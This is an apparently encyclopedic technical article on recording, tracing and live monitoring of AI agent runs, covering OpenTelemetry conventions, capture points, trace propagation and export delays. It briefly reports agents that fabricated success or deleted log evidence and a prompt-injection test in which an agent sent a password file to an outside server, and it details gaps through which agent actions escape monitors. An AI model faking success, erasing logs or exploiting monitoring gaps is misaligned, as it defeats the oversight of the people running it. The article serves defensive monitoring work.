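# Live tracing and replay of AI agent runs for real-time monitoring

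## What an agent run is and why people record it

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing and using tools over many steps. It might fix a bug in a program, book a flight or handle a customer's complaint. Tracing software records what happens at each step, so people and other programs can read the record while the agent works or afterward. Replay uses this record to rerun all or part of the work. Engineers built most tracing and replay tools for debugging, but companies also use them to watch agents that can reach real accounts, files and payment systems, where some mistakes are hard to undo.

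### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send money, so a program around it, called the harness, does those things. The harness gives the model its instructions, and the model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something such as run a command or look up a record. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software development agent, and adds that the Codex harness also works with other models. The harness and the model are separate, and either can be at fault when something goes wrong.

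*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how models usually use tools. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the text, contains descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a structured request for a tool, and a separate server runs the tool and returns the result. Many developers use a shared standard for this exchange, the Model Context Protocol, so they don't have to reformat every tool for every model.

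The text sent to the model grows as the work goes on. OpenAI explains that with each new user message, the harness sends the whole conversation so far, including earlier tool calls. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent might fill it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Harnesses therefore summarise or drop older material, but no good theory exists for deciding what to drop. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, note that a fact from step 1 may turn out to be critical at step 19. To explain what the model did at step 19, someone reading the record later needs the text the model received at that step, which can differ from the full history of the run.

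An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of the job. Each sub-agent runs its own loop and returns its final answer as input to the agent that started it. Because a model decides during the run whether to start a sub-agent and what to ask of it, nobody can know in advance which agents will call which others. The number of steps and the total cost are also unknown beforehand, and the same instructions can lead to different steps in different runs.

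### An invented example

The following case is invented. A support agent at an online shop must refund one order.

1. It reads the customer's ticket.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It reads the refund policy, but the copy it finds is out of date. This step finishes 9 seconds after the start.
4. It computes the amount.
5. It sends the refund, at 21 seconds.
6. It emails the customer, at 26 seconds.

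No tool call fails. The policy file opens, the sum is right under the old rules, and the payment service accepts the payment. The error occurs at step 3 and the harm at step 5, when the wrong amount leaves the shop's account. A person or program could have stopped the payment in the twelve seconds between those steps.

### The words for the record

Everything from the ticket to the email is one *run*, which is a single execution of an agent on one task, from first instruction to last action. A *span* is the record of one operation within the run, such as looking up the order. It holds the operation's start and end times, a pointer to the operation that caused it, and any other details the developer chooses to keep. A *trace* is all the spans of one run, linked into a tree. If the support agent had passed the arithmetic to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's model calls would appear as branches under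 step 4.

A *transcript* is the readable text of the run: the instructions, what the model wrote, the tool calls and their results. Usage varies, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms. The distinction is still useful because a trace shows timing and structure, while people read a transcript to judge whether the agent behaved sensibly. Many transcripts include a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. In the refund run, it might contain a line about which policy applies. That line can be a clue to why the model acted, but it is also model output and may be wrong about the cause.

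The best unit to study is unsettled. Steinder and Franke consider a single model call too small, and think a full run takes a lot of work to examine. Engineers would like to see how the agent behaves across many runs of the same task, but a deployed agent usually performs a given task only once.

### Why "success" in the log proves little

Web services return a status code for each request. In HTTP, the protocol of the web, code 200 means that the server handled the request successfully, and operators have long taken a stream of 200s as a sign of health, although it was never a perfect one. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introductory guide of a widely used open-source tracing project, gives the example of a shop that is online 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them. A programmer can write down the right answer in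 that case and test for it, but an agent's instructions are in ordinary language, and checking whether it followed them often requires interpreting what they mean.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that ordinary checks miss. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every call returns a success code, and the only fault is the order of the calls. In the second, an agent handling expense claims reads a receipt for a sightseeing tour, classifies it as a conference activity, checks the policy and pays. Each span completes normally.

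The agent's closing message is not reliable evidence either. Anthropic separates the transcript from the *outcome*, the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the only way to check is to look for the reservation in the airline's database. When such a message is false, it is usually a mistake. But Steinder and Franke cite research in which agents under pressure fabricated success or deleted evidence from logs, and they want the platform to keep an audit record that the agent cannot modify.

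Errors can also take many steps to cause a visible failure. In an example from Steinder and Franke, an agent reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18 as a result. Someone who looks only at step 18 will repair the wrong thing.

Wang and colleagues measured how much it helps to catch such errors early. They built 32 small tasks. In one, a refund task, the agent reads a policy and two order records and must update the right order. In most trials they planted one bad decision, such as picking the wrong order, skipping the policy check, or relying on an outdated observation. Every update to an order left a permanent audit entry, so an agent could correct the order afterwards but could not erase the record of having changed the wrong one. The researchers ran each task three times, for a total of 96 trials, and scored both the final state and whether the agent had avoided unsafe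 operations.

| What happened during the run | Correct final state | No unsafe operation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Agent told of failure at the end, then allowed to repair | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Detector reads the run and interrupts it | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |

Repairing the damage afterward fixed nearly every final state but did not improve safety. Interrupting the agent did, because in most trials the interruption came before the damage. The detector caught all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean ones. That score is better than anyone should expect elsewhere, because the researchers had planted the faults themselves in short, tidy tasks. Some runs still failed because the agent had done something irreversible before the next check.

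### Monitoring and observability

*Monitoring* means watching for known signs of trouble. Someone decides in advance that a certain error rate or payment size is suspicious, and an alarm goes off when it occurs. *Observability* means recording enough about a system to answer questions that nobody thought of beforehand. OpenTelemetry calls the problems that observability is meant for "unknown unknowns". Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether one must choose the question before the failure or can form it afterwards.

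Honeycomb, which sells observability software, seems right that AI failures are harder to anticipate than conventional ones. A wrong answer or a badly chosen document is harder to predict than a full disk, and an alarm designed for full disks won't detect it. But Honeycomb also claims that systems mostly failed in familiar ways before AI, which is a little convenient for its business. Google's engineers were already complaining in 2010 about odd behaviour that they could not reproduce.

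In the refund case, a shop might have an alarm for failed tool calls and another for refunds above some limit. If the wrong amount is below the limit, neither goes off. A week later an employee notices the old policy and wants to know which other runs used it. The employee can find out only if the spans from step 3 include the document's version or text. By OpenTelemetry's standard, instrumentation (the code that produces spans while the agent works) is good if developers can investigate a problem without adding more. Many agents don't meet this standard, since ordinary OpenTelemetry spans, as Steinder and Franke point out, don't record how fresh a piece of memory was or where a piece of reasoning came from. The shop needs observability to discover a problem like the stale policy, but once the employee has found it, the shop can monitor for it with a rule that compares version numbers at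 every read.

### Where the tools came from

Spans and traces come from the large web services of the 2000s. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system that Google built. One search query could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw that the answer was slow could not tell which service was responsible. Dapper gave each request an identifier that travelled with it from machine to machine, so that software could later assemble the records into a tree. Google always left tracing on, because unusual behaviour is often impossible to reproduce, but it kept only a sample. Recording every request slowed web search by about 16% on average, and the first production version kept roughly one request in 1,024. The engineers argued that in a busy service any notable pattern would occur thousands of times.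 That argument is much weaker for an agent that sends one wrong refund. To protect privacy, Dapper also left out message contents unless a developer chose to add them. A trace of the refund run made this way would show a normal file read at step 3. Dapper was good at showing which part of a system was slow but less reliable at showing why. It began as a debugging aid and grew into a monitoring platform, with uses its designers had not planned, such as checking that programs used proper authentication and encryption.

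Replay comes from debuggers. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, which Mozilla developed to debug its Firefox browser. A processor mostly does the same thing when it gets the same inputs, so rr records what reaches a program from outside, mainly the operating system's responses and the exact timing of interruptions. To replay the program, rr feeds these back in, and the program goes through the same states as before, down to the contents of memory. It does not touch real files again, because rr supplies the recorded results. For programs that do little in parallel, recording and replay took less than twice the normal running time. The developers had in mind elusive test failures and also "black box" analysis of failures in deployed systems, similar to how investigators use a flight recorder. An engineer can likewise record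 what reaches an agent's harness from outside, including the model's responses and the tool results. If a replay calls the model again instead of using the recorded responses, identical input may produce a different response, and the kinds of agent replay differ in how they deal with this. The designers of rr also assumed that the recorded program would not deliberately sabotage the recording, which someone using a trace to guard against a misbehaving agent cannot assume.

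The practice of storing many runs for comparison comes from machine-learning research, where people try many combinations of dataset, model and settings and soon lose track of which gave which result. *The Sacred Infrastructure for Computational Research* (2017) presents an early tool for recording these runs, with a web dashboard for comparing them. Databricks followed with MLflow, which it said could log an experiment with a few lines of code (*Introducing MLflow*, 2018). In *Demonstration of MLflow*, Zumar, Chen and colleagues (2019) define a run as containing the code, parameters, input data, measured results and any output files. A run was typically the training of one model, and researchers cared more about which run scored best than about the order of events inside it. Later versions of MLflow also record that order. AWS's *Fully managed MLflow 3.0 now available on Amazon SageMaker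 AI* (2025) advertises a move from experiment tracking to "end-to-end observability", and MLflow 3.14, from 2026, traces the coding agent Claude Code and puts traces in a queue for people to review. Microsoft also documents using MLflow 3 to have language models continuously judge a sample of the traffic from deployed agents.

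## How a run is turned into a trace

The harness is the natural place to record an agent, because every model call and tool call in the loop passes through it. Each time an operation begins, the instrumentation does the same few things:

1. It opens a span and gives it an identifier. It also stores the identifiers of the trace and of the parent span.
2. It notes the start time and attaches what it already knows as attributes, such as the kind of operation and the name of the model.
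3. The operation runs.
4. It attaches what only the result can supply, such as an error type or the number of tokens (the chunks of text, often parts of words, that models read and write).
5. It notes the end time, closes the span and sends it to storage.

Spans arrive in storage as separate records. A child usually closes before its parent, so the root span, which covers the whole run and has no parent, tends to arrive last. The storage software gathers the records with the same trace identifier and places each one under its parent. No single record contains the whole tree, so a wrong or missing parent identifier detaches a branch.

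*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes how to trace agents written in Python. Its package replaces each public method of the agent with a wrapper that takes the same arguments. The wrapper assigns identifiers, writes a "start" event with a summary of the arguments, and calls the original method. If the method succeeds, the wrapper writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If it fails, the wrapper writes an "error" event and passes the error on so the agent can handle it as usual.

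AgentTrace sorts these events into three "surfaces". The *operational* surface holds method calls, with their status and duration. The *cognitive* surface holds prompts, model output and any reasoning text that the model returns. The *contextual* surface holds dealings with outside systems, such as databases, files and web services. The paper writes the scheme as

L(S : E : C) → R

where a logging function L takes a surface S, an event E and its metadata C, and produces a structured record R. Every record has the same outer fields: a unique identifier, the surface, the trace and span identifiers, a timestamp and the body of the event. For step 3 of the refund run, S is "contextual", E is the reading of the policy file, and C includes the time and the identifiers that tie the reading to the run.

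When a model's reply contains a marked reasoning passage, the wrapper cuts the passage out, logs it and returns only the answer to the agent. This changes the text available to an agent that would otherwise have carried its reasoning into the next step, so AlSayyad and colleagues' description of the wrapper as non-intrusive is not quite right.

### The refund run as a span tree

Below is the invented refund run, with attribute names from OpenTelemetry. The model, the provider and all values are made up.

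```
invoke_agent refund-agent              0.0–27.0 s
│    gen_ai.operation.name = invoke_agent
│    gen_ai.agent.name = refund-agent
│    gen_ai.conversation.id = ticket-5512
├── chat model-a                       0.0–1.6 s
├── execute_tool read_ticket           1.6–2.0 s
├── chat model-a                       2.0–4.3 s
├── execute_tool look_up_order         4.3–4.9 s
├── chat model-a                       4.9–8.8 s
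├── execute_tool read_policy           8.8–9.0 s
│    gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool
│    gen_ai.tool.name = read_policy
├── chat model-a                       9.0–21.0 s
│    gen_ai.operation.name = chat
│    gen_ai.provider.name = example_ai
│    gen_ai.request.model = model-a
│    gen_ai.response.model = model-a-2026-09
│    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 4210
│    gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 380
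│    gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
├── execute_tool send_refund           21.0–21.4 s
├── chat model-a                       21.4–26.0 s
├── execute_tool send_email            26.0–26.3 s
└── chat model-a                       26.3–27.0 s
```

The six steps become twelve spans because the harness calls the model before every tool call and once more for the closing message. Step 4, the arithmetic, has no tool span because it happens inside the long model call that starts at 9 seconds and ends with a request to send the refund.

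The tree doesn't include the text of the old policy. That text goes in the `gen_ai.tool.call.result` attribute of the `read_policy` span, but only if developers choose to record it.

### OpenTelemetry's names for agent operations

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for operations and attributes, so that different teams don't give the same thing different names. Greptime, which sells a database for this kind of data, dates the project's generative AI working group to April 2024 in *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). The group began with model calls and later added agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

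Three operations make up most agent traces. `invoke_agent` covers an agent's work on a task, `chat` covers one call to a model, and `execute_tool` covers one use of a tool. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an `invoke_agent` span has the kind CLIENT when the agent runs as a remote service, and may be INTERNAL when it runs in the same process as its caller. Other operations cover creating an agent, retrieving documents, planning, and running a fixed workflow.

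OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation name and provider name on every model-call span. The span must also include the requested model if it is available, and an error type if the call failed. Token counts are recommended but not required, so a trace can comply with the conventions and still lack the data needed to calculate what a run cost.

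Where token counts do appear, the input count should include tokens the provider served from its cache, and the cached tokens should also be listed separately. Greptime adds that the instrumentation should report billable tokens when a provider gives both used and billable counts, and should omit the field if it can't get a count efficiently. Two other attributes help when an agent's behaviour changes for no obvious reason. `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name of the model the harness requested, while `gen_ai.response.model` holds the name of the model that produced the response, often a specific dated version. The provider's name is less reliable because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the instrumentation may record "openai" for a model that someone else runs. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the model names and the server address as well.

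A trace does not include message content by default. A developer can turn on attributes that record the system instructions, input messages and output messages, but OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. The input messages must be in the order the harness sent them to the model. If these attributes are on and the text has not been truncated, a reader can see what the model received at a given step, even if the harness had dropped older material by then.

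Greptime describes two ways to store content once content capture is turned on. The text can go on the span itself, which is convenient, but spans have size limits and everyone with access to the trace can read it. Or it can go into separate storage with its own access rules, and the span holds only a link. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes of data. Some products send content by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, the add-ins that put Claude into Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook send prompt text and tool inputs and outputs with every trace once an organisation has set up a place to receive them.

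For monitoring, the setting that controls whether spans include content matters more than most others. Without content, a monitor can still catch an agent that calls the same tool forty times or spends an hour on a two-minute task. But it has very little information about what the agent did, so it can't check, for example, whether a payment was for the right amount.

MCP has its own spans. When a harness calls a tool through MCP, the client opens a span such as `tools/call look_up_order`, and the server that runs the tool opens a second span with the same name under it. Their attributes include the MCP method, session and request number. If the harness already has an `execute_tool` span for the call, the MCP instrumentation should add its attributes to that span rather than create a duplicate. A separate event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, attaches a score or label to an operation. OpenTelemetry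 does no judging itself, but a scanner could use this event to put its verdict next to the step it judged.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The conventions have changed with every recent release. Greptime lists the changes up to v1.41.

| Release | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| v1.37 | Three attributes for instructions, input and output replace one event per message; `gen_ai.system` becomes `gen_ai.provider.name` |
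| v1.38 | Event for evaluation results; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| v1.39 | MCP conventions |
| v1.40 | Span for document retrieval; counts of cached tokens |
| v1.41 | Tool name required in the span's name; count of reasoning tokens; workflow span; separate treatment of remote and local agents |
| v1.42 | Definitions move out to a separate repository |

The largest change came in v1.37. Under the old scheme, a long conversation produced many small events, which people found hard to search.

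OpenTelemetry has made the move listed in the last row, so that the AI conventions can change on their own schedule. It created the new repository in May 2026, and the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now directs readers there. When Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, checked the new repository on 21 August 2026, the conventions were still labelled "Development", the status for work that may change, and the repository had no official release.

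Greptime considers building on the conventions a reasonable bet anyway, since the main concepts have settled. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway for AI traffic, recommends fixing a version and testing against it, which seems safer for monitoring. OpenTelemetry tells existing instrumentation to keep producing the old format, v1.36 or earlier, unless the developer sets an environment variable to request the newest one. A company may therefore have both formats in one database. An alarm that searches for `gen_ai.provider.name` will find nothing in spans that still use `gen_ai.system`, and it will not report an error. Someone would probably notice an empty chart on a dashboard, but they could mistake a silent alarm for a sign that the agent is behaving well.

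### Where to record from

Developers can record a run from inside the agent's framework, from a gateway that model traffic passes through, from the company that runs the model, or from the operating system. The choice largely determines coverage, the share of the agent's activity that ends up in the trace. Recording may also slow the agent down, but few people have measured by how much. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures the slowdown from recording at the operating system.

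| Point of capture | In the record | Not in the record | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework or harness | Model calls, tool calls, sub-agents, reasoning text that the model returns | What a command does once it is running; frameworks that nobody has instrumented | None reported for AgentTrace |
| Gateway | Models requested and served, tokens, delays, errors, routing | Local tools and planning; calls that go around the gateway | None reported by Wang |
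| Model provider | Agent turns, model calls, tool use, tokens | Other companies' models; effects on the customer's own machines | None in Anthropic's announcement |
| Operating system | Files, programs, network connections, decrypted model traffic | Work on other machines; traffic that the probes cannot decrypt | 0.4% to 4.9% more running time |

Recording code inside the agent framework or harness gives the most readable trace because it has access to the names of agents and tools and the order in which the loop called them, but it takes work to maintain. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work needed for each new framework: finding places to attach the recording code, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result, and keeping it working as the framework changes. The project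 has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

Zheng and colleagues object that an agent can bypass framework code with a single shell command. The harness records that the agent ran a script and that the script succeeded, but not what the script did or which programs it started. This objection is serious for agents that write and run code, but weaker for the refund agent, which has five fixed tools and no shell.

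AlSayyad and colleagues say that AgentTrace has low overhead because most calls produce only two events and the software exports them in batches in the background, but they did not measure the overhead. They also made sure that a logging failure never stops the agent. This is sensible for a debugging tool, but it means that a deployed agent can make a payment with no record of it. A company that needs complete records would want the agent to stop when logging fails, at least for payments.

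**Gateway.** A gateway is a server between a company's applications and the models they use. It can record every team's model calls without any team having to change its agent. Wang acknowledges that a gateway does not produce a complete agent trace by itself, because planning, document retrieval and tools inside the application don't pass through it.

A gateway's trace can still include tool results, because the harness sends them back to the model. If the gateway keeps message content, it would have the text of the old refund policy. But it would have only the harness's report of each result, with no independent evidence of what the tool did. TrueFoundry's gateway can also leave content out of the traces it exports, in which case they would not include the policy text.

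General web proxies have begun to produce spans too. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Traces Turns the Proxy Layer into OpenTelemetry Spans* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's new tracing covers security rules, caching and routing. Those spans could show where an agent's web request was slow or blocked, but not why the agent made it.

**Model provider.** On 14 October 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of trace export from its own platform. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), every agent turn, model call and tool use arrives in the customer's tracing software as a trace that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions and includes delays, token counts and identifiers. The export covers Managed Agents (Anthropic's service for running agents), the Messages API (through which programs call Claude) and Anthropic's software libraries. The libraries export traces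 automatically, but customers must enter a destination in a settings page for the other two. Daws (2026), in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*, reports that MLflow became a supported destination in November and that Claude Code can be included through configuration alone.

This takes less work than instrumenting a framework and is probably the quickest way for a small company to get any trace at all. How much the trace covers depends on where the agent's loop runs. If a customer's harness calls Claude and then runs the tools itself, Anthropic's servers receive the request for a refund and, later, the reported result. The payment itself doesn't pass through those servers, and neither do calls to another company's model.

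Anthropic advises customers to review an agent's traces and "then widen its access as it proves reliable". This works only for the actions that the traces record. If a trace leaves out what an agent's scripts do, the agent may look reliable for months, yet wider access would do the most damage through those scripts.

**Operating system.** AgentSight records from outside the agent using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) and report events. One set of probes attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in common libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies the text going to and from the model while it is unencrypted. Another set reports when a process starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes unrelated to the agent.

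AgentSight then uses three clues to join its two streams, what the model wrote and what the machine did. It records which process started which, so that it can trace a program back to the agent that started it. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply. It also compares file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with those in the events that follow. A second language model checks the combined record for signs of trouble.

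The researchers timed Claude Code on three jobs, running each job three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading through a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%, which the paper rounds to "less than 3%". This is a rough figure because there were so few runs. A language model's running time varies, so a difference of about one second in the code-writing job could easily come from the model. The times also don't measure what the second model costs. Still, the overhead is clearly not large, and only a much worse result would rule the method out.

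In one test, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent read the machine's password file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the chain of events from the web page to the upload and reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model rated the chain a likely attack. In another test, AgentSight identified an agent that kept repeating the same failing web search. These single cases show that the method can work, but with no count of false alarms or repeated trials, they don't show how reliable it is.

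Zheng and colleagues claim that their three clues "definitively establish" cause and effect, but elsewhere in the paper they call the matching heuristic, which is fairer. If an agent writes a script and has the system's scheduler run it overnight, the script starts under the scheduler's process, hours after the model's reply, and AgentSight would have only the file name to link the two. AgentSight would also miss the model's text if the agent used an encryption library without a probe. The method needs access to the machine, so it can't be used for an agent that runs on someone else's servers. In the refund case, the probes would catch the connection to the payment company and the model's text about the refund, but nothing that happened at the payment company.

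AlSayyad and colleagues criticise AgentSight for revealing little about an agent's intentions. That seems overstated, since AgentSight reads the same prompts and replies that their own cognitive surface stores. It does lack information about the framework's structure, such as which sub-agent made a call when several run in one process.

General-purpose kernel tracing is now a standard product. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF instrumentation on 30 October. It records request rates, errors, delays and connections between services for programs on Linux, without changes to their source code. For an agent run, it would supply the system-level part of the trace, but something else would have to connect that part to the model's text.

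### Carrying the trace from one program to another

Inside one program, the instrumentation always has the current span at hand and can use it as the parent of the next. When the work moves to another program, the identifiers have to travel with the request, as they did in Dapper. The usual format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its main field, `traceparent`, looks like this in an example from the Model Context Protocol documents:

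`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The traceparent header sent with a request has four parts, in this order: the version of the format, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and digits that show whether the caller is keeping the trace, since some systems store only a sample. The program that receives the request opens its own span with the same trace identifier and the calling span as its parent.

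On the web, `traceparent` travels in the request header. Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages may instead go through a local pipe, which has no headers, so the identifiers travel in the message's `_meta` field. The MCP standard reserves the plain names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` there. It warns that traces will break if one developer writes `traceparent` and another writes `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. Each program would then send correct identifiers under a name the other doesn't check. The same concern came up over `_meta.traceparent` and `_meta.otel.traceparent` in the Agent Client Protocol, a separate protocol that also has a `_meta` field.

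Software support for passing these identifiers is still uneven. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds them to outgoing MCP calls through a public setting. It has to modify private parts of version 1 of the MCP library to read them on a server in the same process, but version 2 reads them without modification. FastMCP, software for building MCP servers, lets a developer turn off its spans but keep passing the identifiers along, so that a database call further down still attaches to the right trace. Turning tracing off completely also stops the identifiers.

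When the identifiers don't arrive, the receiving program starts a new trace. Greptime describes how, with MCP, this leaves the agent and the tool server producing separate traces with nothing to link them. If this happened at step 5 of the refund run, the shop's trace would show a successful call to `send_refund`, but the payment server's record of the amount would be in a different trace. An engineer could try to match the two by time, order number or MCP session. That is manageable for one refund, but manual matching isn't reliable for a live monitor with a twelve-second limit.

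The same problem is more serious with sub-agents, because a whole branch of decisions can go missing. A sub-agent in the same process as its parent usually inherits the current span. If it runs as a remote service, the request to it must include `traceparent`. If it starts as a separate program on the same machine, it can receive `traceparent` through an environment variable, a setting that a program passes to the programs it starts. OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise that method in 2026. Running an agent as a separate program is common. According to Anthropic, its Agent SDK, a library for building agents, runs Claude Code as a child process, and Claude Code itself records the spans.

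AgentSight avoids part of this difficulty on a single machine, because the kernel tracks which process started which even if no identifier was passed along. When a sub-agent runs on another machine, the parent's trace shows the task sent and the answer returned, with an ordinary success status, so a scanner that reads one trace at a time finds no sign that anything is missing. A simple check is to compare the number of times an agent's tool calls started a sub-agent with the number of `invoke_agent` spans underneath them. If there are fewer spans, some of the work is in another trace or in none.

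## Getting the trace to a reader while the agent is still working

OpenTelemetry's standard software sends a span only after the operation it records has finished. This delay doesn't matter to an engineer who reads the trace the next morning, but a monitor with twelve seconds to stop a payment may get even a complete trace too late.

### Why an ordinary trace is late

OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specifies how spans leave the agent's program. The library calls a span processor when each span starts and again when it ends. Every version of the library must include two processors, both of which pass on only finished spans. The simple processor sends each span as soon as it ends. The batch processor queues finished spans and sends them together when 5 seconds have passed or 512 spans are waiting. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* lists `OTEL_BSP_SCHEDULE_DELAY` as the setting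 for this delay, with the same 5-second default.

Batching delays a span by a few seconds at most when the network is healthy, but the wait for an operation to finish has no limit. If an agent starts a test suite that takes three hours, the program doesn't send the span for that tool call until the suite finishes. A participant in *Spans for long running tasks*, a GitHub discussion among OpenTelemetry users, notes that child spans are sent earlier, but without their parent's attributes or start time.

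In the refund run, the root span holds the agent's name and the ticket number, and it closes at 27 seconds. The agent works out the wrong amount in a model call that starts at 9 seconds and ends at 21, so that span closes just as the payment goes out. Only the span for the policy read closes early enough to help. Unless the developers had copied the ticket number onto every span, a monitor could detect that some run had used an old policy but couldn't identify the customer.

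Some spans never arrive. mladjan-gadzic, in *[feature request] Add PartialActivityProcessor to provide additional visibility to very long-running processes*, complains that a program loses its open spans if it crashes. Those spans include whatever the agent was doing at the time. The batch processor also discards new spans once 2,048 are waiting. It makes one export at a time and allows each up to 30 seconds, so if the receiving server hangs, a program that produces more than about 68 spans a second can fill the queue in that time. A single agent rarely produces spans that fast, but a program that runs hundreds of agents might.

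### Sending records before an operation ends

The easiest remedy is to shorten the batch delay or use the simple processor. A developer can also make the program send everything in the queue immediately, for example after each policy read, although OpenTelemetry advises against this unless absolutely necessary. All three methods send finished spans sooner, but they don't help with spans that are still open.

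To show an operation that is still open, the program has to send something before the operation ends. A *start event* is a short record that an operation has begun. A *partial span* is a copy of an open span with the attributes it has so far. mladjan-gadzic proposes both for .NET programs, which would send one log record when a span starts, "heartbeat" records while it stays open, and one when it ends. *Visibility Challenge*, another GitHub discussion, suggests sending partial spans at fixed intervals, such as every 30 seconds, or often at first and then less often. If the program dies, a separate component would close its open spans and pass them on. G-Research has published an early .NET extension for partial spans (version 0.0.4).

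A heartbeat every 30 seconds is frequent enough for a three-hour test suite but too infrequent for a refund that takes 21 seconds. Developers who need faster updates can write their own span processor, because OpenTelemetry lets a processor keep a reference to each open span and report on all of them in the background. The storage software must then merge the records of each span, or it will count the same operation more than once.

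Events can also be sent as log records, which carry the trace's identifiers but travel separately from the span. OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API* describes a move to this method from events attached to spans, which some software sends only when the span is finished. The default delay for log records is 1 second. The Python library's default was mistakenly 5 seconds until April 2026, when *Fix BatchLogRecordProcessor default schedule_delay_millis to 1000ms per OTel spec* (Manvi2402, 2026) corrected it, so older installations may still have the longer delay.

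In an *event stream*, the program sends each event as it happens, without batching, over a connection that stays open. This is the fastest method, but it can lose records or deliver them out of order. NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs* describes a service that pushes logs in real time from sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs). The service can drop events when it is busy or disconnected, and it keeps only the latest 2,000 lines per sandbox. Those lines are held in memory and lost when the service restarts, so NVIDIA tells users who need a lasting record to also send the logs to separate storage.

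The order of events matters in monitoring because sometimes the order is the fault, as when the scheduling agent cancelled an appointment before it had found a new one. Google Cloud's *Streaming and live tailing log entries* describes a setting that holds records for up to 60 seconds so they can be put in order. A monitor for the refund agent couldn't wait nearly that long, so it would be better to read events as they arrive and sort them by parent identifier and timestamp.

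### Viewers that show unfinished runs

Researchers who test agents have had live views for some time, partly because their runs can last for hours and waste a lot of money when they get stuck. Inspect is an open-source framework for such tests from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its viewer updates itself to show new evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*. According to UK AISI's *inspect eval*, Inspect also logs events in real time by default, and people can watch them in the viewer during a run. For colleagues on other machines to watch, someone has to turn on an option that copies new events to a shared directory, by default every 10 seconds.

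UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes a second method, a set of commands for reading and directing a run from another terminal on the same machine. The commands list unfinished operations and how long each has been running, such as a model call that has been generating for almost seven minutes. If the model streams its reply, the display also shows whether text is still arriving. Otherwise it shows no progress until the whole reply is back, so a slow call looks much like one that has stopped working.

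The commands leave out the agent's own text unless the user requests it, because that text could contain instructions aimed at a model monitoring the run. A monitor that uses these commands to poll for new events may receive a tool call before the call finishes. Later polls will not return that call again with its result, so the monitor has to reread recent events to get it.

METR, which evaluates AI models, runs Inspect on many machines through a platform called Hawk. METR's *Web Viewer* describes a status page that refreshes every few seconds and shows each run's phase, token use and latest event. The page reads live data from Inspect's shared copy, before Hawk has imported the run into its main database. The person who started the evaluation can also stop it there.

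Live views are newer than ordinary logs and have had their own bugs. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in October 2026 Inspect's developers fixed a bug that sometimes made model calls appear with empty inputs if a run finished while someone was reading it. A person would probably refresh the page, but an automatic monitor might judge the empty text and find nothing wrong.

### Adding up the delay

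Export is only one part of the time between a bad step and a response to it. The total is

D = t(capture) + t(export) + t(queue) + t(judgement) + t(notification) + t(intervention)

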